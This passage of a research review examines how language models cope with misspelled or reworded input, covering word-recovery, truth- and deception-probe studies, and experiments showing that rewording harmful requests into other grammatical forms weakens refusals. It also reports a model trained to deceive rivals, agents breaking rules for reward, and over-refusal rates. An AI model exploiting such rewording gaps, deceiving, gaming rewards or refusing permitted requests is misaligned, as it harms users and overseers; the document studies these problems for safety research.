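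In the 70-billion-parameter model, the representations of heavily scrambled words instead became less similar to those of the originals in the later layers. Wei and colleagues think the model may have reinterpreted them as unrelated words. It may also have stored the word's meaning somewhere they didn't measure, since they compared only the last piece of the word.

This result and that of Tsuji and colleagues seem to conflict because the two experiments tested different things. Sperduti and Moreo's count of confusable words suggests that a long word with its first and last letters in place is rarely ambiguous, so context adds little. The typo experiment inserted random characters into words as short as "young", which are harder to identify from their letters alone. It also measured whether the model found the right answer, which requires combining the repaired word with the rest of the definition.

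Because the models process text from left to right, words after the scrambled one could not affect the state that Wei and colleagues measured. If "relatinioshp" is followed by "with the dictator", any help from those later words will show up in the states of later tokens. Tsuji and colleagues inferred the importance of context from where the typo neurons were and how widely the heads spread their attention, but never varied the context itself. A model could well recover most of a word from its letters and then use context to resolve the rest. Researchers could test this by repeating the scrambling experiment with short, ambiguous words such as "from" and "form", and measuring later tokens as well.

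Neither study shows that the model needs the rebuilt word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that it does. The researchers gave three models correctly spelled questions in which every letter was a separate token. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to the hidden state of any letter in the question. By this measure, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens.

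The researchers then subtracted the part of each letter's state that pointed towards the recovered word, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. The models' accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in an early layer but hardly changed when it started in a late one. The models therefore seem to need the word early on, and losing it after they have used it does little harm. Part of the difference may arise because starting earlier also means intervening in more layers. Blocking attention between the letters of the same word in the early layers reduced both recovery and accuracy, which suggests that the letters have to exchange information to form the word.

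The amount of recovery doesn't predict robustness across model families. On easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered about 54% of tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama recovered most of its words only in later layers, which may be too late to help. Removing the roughly one quarter it recovered early did a lot of damage.

Rebuilding words helps explain how a model copes with token sequences it has never seen. But a spellchecker can also turn "youneg" into "young" without knowing what a swan is. The evidence so far covers recovering the word, which is still surface form, not what the model then does with it.

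### From the damaged word to the answer

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) traced the effect of damage through the whole model. They used *activation patching*. In this method, researchers run a model on a damaged text, replace part of its internal state with the state from the clean text, and measure how the score of the right answer changes. In the swan question, they would replace the state at "youneg" with the state at "young" and check how much the score of "cygnet" rises.

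The experiments used five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, as well as small models trained only to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. In the early layers, patching the damaged positions had the largest effect. In later layers, patching the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the final layers almost all of the effect came from patching the last position. This shows where the damage matters at each stage. But a model always predicts from the last position, so relevant information has to end up there whether or not anything needs repair.

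The number models' training data contained no damaged sequences, yet the larger model still got half of its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted. Pattern coverage can't explain this as the result of similar errors in training. These models also had only attention heads and no neurons of the kind Tsuji and colleagues studied, so at least some repair is possible without such neurons. But number sequences are very repetitive. If a sequence goes up in twos, any few intact numbers reveal the rule, while a short question may contain its key word only once. Further training on sequences that were 50% corrupted also raised the level of corruption at which the same model's accuracy fell to half, from 40% to 90%.

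In the number models, similar states went with right answers. When the model recovered, its state at the last position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the clean state. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. The pattern was less clear in the language models, where the states for misspelled text often stayed close to the clean ones whether the answer was right or wrong. Two states can therefore be very similar overall and still differ in the few respects that decide the answer, so a high similarity score isn't enough to show that a model has kept the meaning.

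### Do true and false statements stay apart?

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. It tests for a particular piece of information instead of measuring overall similarity. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

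Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to test whether a model's record of what is true survives a change of form. They took ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and four datasets of true and false statements or of questions paired with right and wrong answers. They altered the texts in five ways:

- *Typos:* one to five characters added, deleted or replaced at random.
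- *Punctuation noise:* a stray symbol every 5 to 25 characters.
- *Unusual word order:* sentences rearranged to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have".
- *Translation:* French and Spanish versions by a translation model.
- *Negation:* an added "not", which makes true statements false and false ones true.

The researchers trained a new probe on each altered set of texts. This matters because an old probe could fail even if the information had only moved to a different part of the model's state. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. For OLMo, whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity also tended to contain word sequences that were rarer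 in that data.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly at first, with an AUC of at least 0.96. Separation got worse as typos, punctuation noise and unusual word order made the text less familiar. Translation also reduced it, even though it didn't measurably raise perplexity. The table shows the slope of AUC against perplexity for one of the two types of probe, where a more negative slope means a steeper fall.

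| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on how closely a statement resembles their training data. This describes the Llama and OLMo models better than Gemma 3, whose slopes are mostly close to zero. The especially steep slopes of the 70-billion-parameter model also call for caution. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't fall below −1, so the scale must be different. If the slope is measured per unit of perplexity,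 a model whose perplexity rises only slightly on altered text will have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUC.

The researchers also checked whether the decline was confined to things the models didn't know. They selected MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their unaltered form. Its probes started from a higher AUC on these questions, but it fell about as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. The internal separation therefore declined even on questions the model had originally answered correctly. However, the model may have got many of the altered versions wrong, in which case its accuracy and the internal separation declined together.

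The separation was fairly stable for sociology and marketing but fell sharply for high school world history. Subjects with more familiar wording were not reliably more stable, which counts against a simple version of pattern coverage. World history questions tend to be long, so the difference may reflect the questions more than the model's knowledge of the subject.

Negation had no effect on the probes' AUC, and Haller and colleagues suggest that the models' internal record of truth is robust to it. The test can't establish this, because they trained a new probe on a set in which every statement was negated. If "not" had no effect on a model's internal state, "Paris is not in France" would produce the same state as "Paris is in France", but with the label "false". The new probe could learn the reversed labels and achieve the same AUC as before. A better test would train one probe on a mixture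 of plain and negated statements. When the researchers asked Llama directly about negated statements, its judgements got worse.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe reads one state in one layer with one method. If it fails to find some information, that information may be gone, but it may also be somewhere else or in a form the probe didn't learn. This resembles the distinction between competence and performance in a model's answers, and in both cases the remedy is to change the conditions and test again.

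A truth probe sometimes scores much higher when it reads a different token. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe tested on models playing characters who say false things scored 0.628 when it read the last token of the statement and 0.900 when it read the token that marks the end of the turn. Haller and colleagues always read the statement's last token. They also chose the layer that worked best on unaltered text and used it for the altered versions, where the information could have been easier to read in a different layer.

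A probe can also fail because it learned to detect the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn to detect the answer instead of the true value. It would then give the wrong value with rivals, where the two are always opposites.

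In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play this game, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This is far below chance and means the probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, as it would if it had learned to detect the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in the same layer, so the true value was still available there. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may also have helped.

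Haller and colleagues retrained their probe for each condition. A difference between two retrained probes may come from the probes and not from the model. For example, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B the same game with differently worded instructions. On one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained on another wording and reused unchanged scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly with allies.

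*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which Jayabahu cites, bears more directly on surface form. Kumar trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUC was at least 0.998 on clean text but collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on a variety of styles had an average AUC between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. The information had evidently survived the change of style, and the first probes had been trained on too narrow a range of text to detect it.

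Similar doubts apply to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). A probe for honesty scored almost 1 on the original questions and only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, and the researchers conclude that the signal was tied to the wording. But they used the original probe without retraining it or varying its training questions, so the result shows mainly that this probe didn't transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.926 for a probe that detects correct answers, but its paraphrases only added openings such as "To be precise" to the same answers, which is a far easier test.

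These replies weaken Haller and colleagues' conclusion but don't refute it. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the altered texts, which at least partly addresses the narrow training that Kumar identified. Kumar also studied deception, and only in Gemma 3, a family in which Haller and colleagues had found little decline. And the Llama model's direct judgements of the altered statements also got worse, so the problem can't be entirely in the probes. But a few random edits to a short statement may have removed the fact it was about. The results show at most that unfamiliar wording makes the truth of a statement harder to read from certain states in certain models. To learn whether the information is lost, researchers could train one probe on several kinds of alteration, try every layer and more than one token, and compare the probe's result on each altered statement with the model's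 own answer.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from a model's state, but not that the model uses it or that adjusting the state will change the answer. The same limits apply to probes that test whether a model has recognised a request as harmful. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the input that the model kept but didn't use. Copying can't explain every case, because when the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only later. Jayabahu also tried to push the model trained to deceive towards the truth by adding the direction that the successful probe had found to the model's state. At the strengths and layers tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

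## Testing whether refusals survive the same changes of wording

A harmful request stays harmful when someone misspells or rewords it, so a refusal should survive these changes just as a correct answer should. There is less reason to expect that it will, because safety examples are much less varied than pretraining text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term *mismatched generalisation* for cases where a model's abilities extend to encoded and other unusual inputs that its safety training does not cover.

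When a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, it may not have recognised that the new version is harmful, in which case it has understood less than its other answers suggest. Or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway, because its refusals depend partly on something other than harm. If so, better comprehension won't be enough to make a model safer.

### One request in eight grammatical forms

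In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied which of these happens when only the grammar changes. They tested 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar. All 200 are imperatives, like "Name the word for a young swan". The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms meant to keep the meaning, and they inspected samples of the results.

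Each model had ten tries at every harmful request, and failed if any of its answers was harmful. A *guard model*, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. It agreed with human labels on 91.7% of a sample of 120. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labelled an answer as a refusal when a person thought the model had complied, so its errors probably make the models look slightly safer than they are.

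Every model answered a larger share of harmful requests in at least one of the other forms than it did when they were phrased as imperatives. In each model's worst form, the increase ranged from 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably more robust, since in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, the larger of the two models had the larger increase.

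These figures describe what a persistent user could get, which is much worse than the result of a typical try. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, it has about a 10% chance of giving at least one in ten independent tries. If the chance per try rises to 10%, the chance over ten tries rises to 65%, so a rise of 9 points per try appears as a rise of about 56 points in the score. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues used for their internal analysis, the rise was 60 points over ten tries, but 24 points when the model always chose the most probable next token and so gave only one answer.

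Reporting each model's worst form also makes the figures larger. To account for this when estimating uncertainty, the researchers chose the worst form again in each random resample of the requests, and they still found the rise in all 16 models.

Changing a request's grammar may also change what it asks for. An order calls for a particular product, while another form may leave room for a general remark, so a model could reasonably give a mild answer. But an answer counted as a failure only if the guard model judged it harmful, so shifts in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

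### Recognising harm without refusing

To check whether the models still recognised the harm, Klerings and colleagues used a simple probe. For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens in each layer. They then calculated the average state of the harmful prompts and the average state of the harmless ones, and gave each new prompt a score:

score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

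The probe uses cosine similarity and labels a prompt harmful if its score, averaged over the layers, is zero or more. The researchers built the probe from 70% of the imperative prompts and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. It was about 70% accurate on every form, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the share of harmful requests the models answered varied a lot between forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still represent the harm internally when the grammar changes, and that the failure occurs between recognising the harm and refusing.

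Gemma 2 2B's answers support this conclusion without relying on the probe. The table uses the researchers' counts for the model's single most probable answers. The last column averages the other two.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| Seven other forms (range) | 76–98% | 70–92% | 83–91% |

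By this measure, the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well in the other forms as in imperatives. But in six of the seven other forms, it refused fewer requests of both kinds. This resembles the answer bias that models showed on damaged text in natural language inference. The test covered only one small model and 100 requests of each kind.

Wording also affects *over-refusal*, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing one word with a harmless synonym made eight models 3 to 28 percentage points less likely to refuse such requests. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), harmless questions about doctors and nursing homes went from never being refused to being refused 64% to 84% of the time, depending on the paraphrase.

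Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's hidden state that largely controls whether it refuses. The team searched the early layers for *features* (components of the hidden state that each ideally stand for one concept) that would strengthen this refusal signal and were more active for imperatives than for another form. One feature had an automatically generated label about imperative verbs and commands.

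Amplifying this feature changed all 97 of the harmful answers Gemma had given to requests in the seven other forms into refusals. Amplifying random features by the same amounts changed about 18% of them. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless requests it had previously answered. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model complied with 23 of the 100 harmful imperatives, but only 8 of its answers contained anything harmful.

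Refusal therefore seems to depend on a combination of harm and grammatical form. When the researchers gave three models 60 everyday requests as imperatives, the models refused at most 1% of the time, so the imperative form isn't enough by itself. It isn't necessary either, because Gemma still refused most harmful requests in the other forms.

The perfect score for the imperative feature is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the feature partly for its expected effect of strengthening refusal and tuned how strongly to amplify it. Random features are a weak comparison, and a stronger one would use features that promote refusal equally but are unrelated to grammar.

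The feature may also be about more than grammar. Klerings and colleagues found similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where amplifying them turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals. Their labels mention instructions and guidance, not imperatives. How directly someone asks for instructions is partly a matter of meaning, so the models may be using a poor sign of harm that isn't purely grammatical.

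### How much does a 70% probe prove?

The probe's 70% accuracy is better than it sounds, because the harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones. The models can probably tell the two apart more accurately than the probe did. Gemma 2 2B's refusals separated harmful from harmless imperatives 88% of the time, so the model must have some information about harm in a form that such a simple probe can miss.

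The probe's stability across the eight forms is weaker evidence. Changing a prompt's grammar usually keeps most of its nouns and verbs, so a probe that detected alarming words would be just as stable as one that detected harm. Each test set also contained only 60 prompts, too few to rule out modest differences between the forms.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how easily this kind of mistake can happen. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%, so a high score on those collections didn't require any information about harm beyond the vocabulary.

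They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The right label was now "harmless", but the probes gave it to only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the usual phrasing of malicious prompts in these collections.

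This criticism applies less to Klerings and colleagues' probe. Its harmful and harmless training prompts were all imperatives from the same benchmark, so a typical "malicious" phrasing would have been less useful for telling them apart. The probe could still have relied on vocabulary, so the result would be more convincing if the probe clearly outperformed a word-counting classifier on the same prompts.

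*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports such a comparison for four other models. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. The probes were therefore using more than individual words. Their lead shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark from different authors, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. They also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, which suggests that they respond partly to how harmful a request appears. The more recent *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does not claim that its improved probe detects true harmfulness.

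*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives better evidence that recognition and refusal are separate inside a model. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, a harm signal separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. The direction of this signal was almost at right angles to that of the refusal signal (cosine similarity 0.16). Such a model could keep a strong harm signal while its refusal signal weakened.

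The evidence makes it likely that a change of grammar weakens a model's refusals more than its recognition of harm. The probe is only part of that evidence. The conclusion applies to ordinary, readable English, but a model may well miss the harm in text that is hard for it to read.

### Did the training examples cause it?

Klerings and colleagues think that post-training taught the models to associate refusals with the most common form of request. They examined the post-training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, and classified the last sentence of each prompt as an imperative or a question. Imperatives made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the dataset and training stage, and 96% to 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

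Some details fit this explanation poorly. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 had a more even mix of questions and imperatives than the rest of the data, yet those models were still sensitive to grammar. Klerings and colleagues argue that the imbalance in the remaining data outweighed this. Apertus had the lowest share of imperatives in its first stage of post-training, at 59%, but the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model had the largest rise. Three datasets are too few to show whether the share of imperatives predicts sensitivity to grammar.

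A training experiment provides better evidence, because it changed only the safety examples. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tulu 3's data. About 1% of the examples concerned safety. One version was trained on no safety examples, another on only imperative ones, and a third on safety examples in varied grammatical forms. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that each version answered at least once in ten tries.

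| Safety examples | Imperatives | Average of the seven other forms | Worst of the seven other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Imperatives only | 0% | 47% | 85% |
| Varied forms | 23% | 10% | 13% |

The model trained only on imperative safety examples refused every harmful imperative but often failed to refuse harmful requests in other forms. Training on varied examples greatly reduced those failures. In the form where the imperatives-only model had failed most, the failure rate fell from 85% to 8%, which Klerings and colleagues describe as a reduction in the worst case. But the model trained on varied examples failed most often on imperatives, at 23%, so the worst case across all eight forms fell from 85% to 23%.

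They suggest two reasons for the new failures on imperatives. The varied set contained fewer imperative safety examples, and the rest of the training data still consisted mostly of orders that the model learned to follow. Adding the varied examples without removing the imperative ones, or training on more data, might prevent many of these failures.

The safety examples do not explain the whole difference, because the version trained without them already answered an average of 70% of harmful requests in the other forms, compared with 38% of those phrased as imperatives. This initial gap may come from pretraining or from the ordinary instructions in the fine-tuning data. Adding imperative safety examples widened the gap from 32 to 47 percentage points but also lowered failures in the other forms from 70% to 47%, so refusal did generalise to unfamiliar grammar, though not very far.

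Training on varied examples didn't noticeably harm the model's general abilities. Its scores on four standard tests differed by less than three points from those of the imperatives-only version, and three of the four scores were higher. But those tests don't show whether the model began to refuse more harmless requests. Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as a way to diagnose the problem rather than a general solution, because nobody can balance a dataset for every feature that might become a false sign of harm.

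Two defences that other researchers designed for other weaknesses didn't remove the problem. One, which teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, reduced the rise for Gemma 2 9B only from 25 points to 19. The other disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. It worked well on imperatives, but harmful requests in other forms mostly triggered an ordinary refusal instead. It also increased refusals of harmless requests.

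Other training methods target the inconsistency directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs direct harmful requests with disguised versions and trains the model to refuse both in the same way. Like *Mood Matters*, it uses varied examples, but its target is the model's own refusal of the direct request. *HARC* (2026) instead trains the model to link its internal harm signal more closely to its refusal signal, because the two diverge in some layers. If Klerings and colleagues' diagnosis is right, this should help even with wordings missing from the training data, provided the harm signal is reliable.

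### Is safety inherently harder to generalise?

Adding more varied examples may not fully solve the problem. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety can be harder to generalise even when training goes perfectly. They study agents, systems that take actions to complete tasks. An agent learns by imitating a teacher on some tasks, where the teacher either follows safety requirements or ignores them. The researchers then measure how far the agent's actions differ from the teacher's on new tasks.

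Their theorem concerns a simple control problem, in which a system's state x changes at each step according to

x(next) = A·x + B·u + D·w

where u is the agent's action, w is an outside disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how heavily each kind of deviation from zero counts against the agent. A fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. For every task there is a best rule for choosing actions, K(Q). The "unsafe" rule ignores the possibility of hostile disturbances, and the "safe" one gives the best result under the worst disturbances allowed.

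The researchers compare the *Lipschitz constants* of the two rules. A Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in a rule's output and the change in its input:

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for any two tasks

If the constant is high, two similar tasks may require very different behaviour, so seeing one tells the agent less about the other. Under certain conditions, the theorem gives

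Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the state can carry over to the next step without any action, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the fraction is 1 / (6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.01, the safe rule must therefore be at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, the fraction is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is more sensitive.

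Roughly, when a state dies away quickly, an agent that ignores disturbances has little to do, whatever the task. An agent that prepares for the worst disturbance still has to act, and the best way to act depends on the task. In simulations, the safe rule was consistently the more sensitive of the two, even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

The researchers also ran experiments in settings their theory doesn't cover. In one, a neural network steered a simulated drone. In another, Llama 3.2 1B learned to imitate GPT-5.2 on tasks in customer-management software, with or without safety requirements such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the average imitation error, which can be compared only within each setting.

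| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids danger zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

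In every setting, the agents imitated the two kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, where any difference was small compared with the errors on new tasks. On new tasks, they imitated the safe teacher much less accurately than the other teacher, though this difference was far smaller for the language model than in the other settings. The errors measure distance from the teacher, not harm, so an agent could behave differently from a safe teacher and still be safe.

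The theory concerns new tasks, not new wordings of the same task. When someone rewords a harmful request without changing its meaning, the right response stays the same, so the model has no complicated relationship between wording and response to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the results of *Mood Matters*. It is more relevant to distinguishing a harmful request from a harmless one that closely resembles it, where a small change in the task reverses the right response. More varied wording in the safety data could fix the grammatical problem without making the model any better at this distinction.

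### An agent that obeyed reworded rules

Some safety training carries over to new wording. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one kind of task, the agent had to complete jobs without exceeding an authorised number of requests to an outside service. Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another on the same reward minus a penalty of 1 for any violation.

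The agents then received 24 new tasks with three restricted allowances, each stated in the original wording and in an equivalent one. The table shows the number of attempts in which an agent broke the rule and earned more than it could have by obeying.

| Agent | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6 of 144 | 4 of 144 |
| Trained on reward alone | 68 of 144 | 67 of 144 |
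| Trained with the penalty | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 |

The new wording barely changed either agent's behavior. The agent trained with a penalty still obeyed the rules, and the agent trained on reward alone still broke them. The penalized agent also used larger allowances when the rules permitted them and completed nearly as much work as the other agent, so it wasn't just being timid.

The count includes only profitable violations. In a related test with a separate limit for each account, the agent trained with the penalty broke the rule in 15 of 96 attempts, 3 of them profitably. It was also less consistent when more than a sentence changed. Shen presented the same workflow, which neither agent had trained on, as warehouse operations, financial settlement, manufacturing quality and public services. The agent finished without a violation in 40 to 42 of 48 attempts in each of the first three settings,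 but in only 22 of 48 in public services. The untrained model also did worst in public services, so that version may have been harder to follow.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why these results contrast with those of *Mood Matters*. Shen's agent could consult the rule, while a chatbot that refuses a harmful request is usually applying a rule it had to infer from examples. The agent also learned from the consequences of its own actions, a kind of training that Slutzky and colleagues didn't study. Shen's experiment used one small model, one new wording of each rule, and no harmful requests. It shows that trained restraint doesn't have to depend on exact wording, but refusals trained in the same way might be less stable.

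### Reasoning from written principles

If inferring the rule is the weak point, developers could teach a model the rule itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea. It argues that conventional safety training makes models reconstruct the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, which leads to poorly placed boundaries between what they answer and what they refuse. The new method has four steps:

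1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model write out its reasoning about a request before it answers.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns both the rules and how to apply them.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, with a reward model that has access to the rules.

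This could make refusals less dependent on wording, because a model that first writes down what the user is asking for can base its decision on that restatement instead of the original phrasing. OpenAI reports that o1, trained in this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It also found that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including its general ability to reason.

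*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) made a closer comparison by giving the same models either ordinary safety training or training on reasoning about policies. The models trained to reason about policies generalised better, giving safe responses to 94% and 95% of disguised harmful requests although their training had included none. They also lost some general ability and refused more harmless requests. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that a similar method improved refusals of unfamiliar kinds of request but did not match the best existing safety training on all of them.

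Later tests suggest that learning to reason about safety doesn't fully replace a model's earlier behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning models as teachers for six smaller models with up to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety rules but still gave some harmful answers. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each request. For many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer, more than half of the samples were safe.

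The student's internal state after a harmful answer tended to be closer to that of the original model, before the safety training. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer whose state was least like the original model's, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but scores on two tests of general ability also fell, by about 8% and 11%. The student seems to remain capable of the old behaviour after learning the new reasoning, and which one appears depends partly on chance. These students were small models copying other models' reasoning, so the problem may be milder in a large model that learns from its own.

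Reasoning also helps only if the model acts on what it works out. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every explicit harmful request, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from the context. The training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 36% in one version and 41% in the other. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reasoning over external policies can make models too cautious, and that training them to judge the intent of a request is enough. The paper's own model still sometimes refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word, so wording can affect refusals even when a model writes out its reasoning.

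Klerings and colleagues suggest teaching safety earlier, while the model is still learning from varied text. They point to *Model spec midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which teaches a model its guiding principles before the usual safety training, to help that training generalise better. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. Evidence is mixed on whether its effects last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers midtrained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about how AI systems behave. Documents about badly behaved systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Documents about well-behaved systems brought no improvement that carried over to more realistic tests of chat and agents.

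OpenAI had better results in another experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations. The models also improved in seemingly unrelated behaviour and were harder to push towards harmful behaviour through hostile prompts or further fine-tuning. Both experiments tested whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, but neither compared responses to the same harmful request in different wordings.

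## Measuring safety and competence on the same altered requests

A developer who finds that a model still answers misspelled and reworded questions correctly might expect it to keep refusing harmful requests after the same edits. To test this, researchers have to alter harmless and harmful requests in the same way and give both to the same model. Comparing separate studies isn't enough, since Romanou and colleagues measured how typos and paraphrases affect accuracy, while Klerings and colleagues measured how grammar affects refusals. Any difference between their results could come from the different edits.

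David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, came closer to a joint test. They gave three small open models 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, each in a clean version and with two levels of typing errors. The lighter level made about three edits per message, such as a wrong neighbouring key or a misplaced capital, and the heavier one put a typo in every second word. A judge model compared each model's answers to the altered prompts with its answers to the clean ones.

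With light typos, 82% to 96% of the answers were equivalent to the originals, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With heavy typos, 50% to 76% were. Across both levels, the models switched between refusing and complying in 27 of 294 comparisons on harmful prompts. Fifteen switches were towards compliance and 12 towards refusal, so the typos made refusals less consistent without clearly making them rarer. An "equivalent" answer may not be correct, however. Three models are also too few to show whether the most competent models under typos were also the safest.

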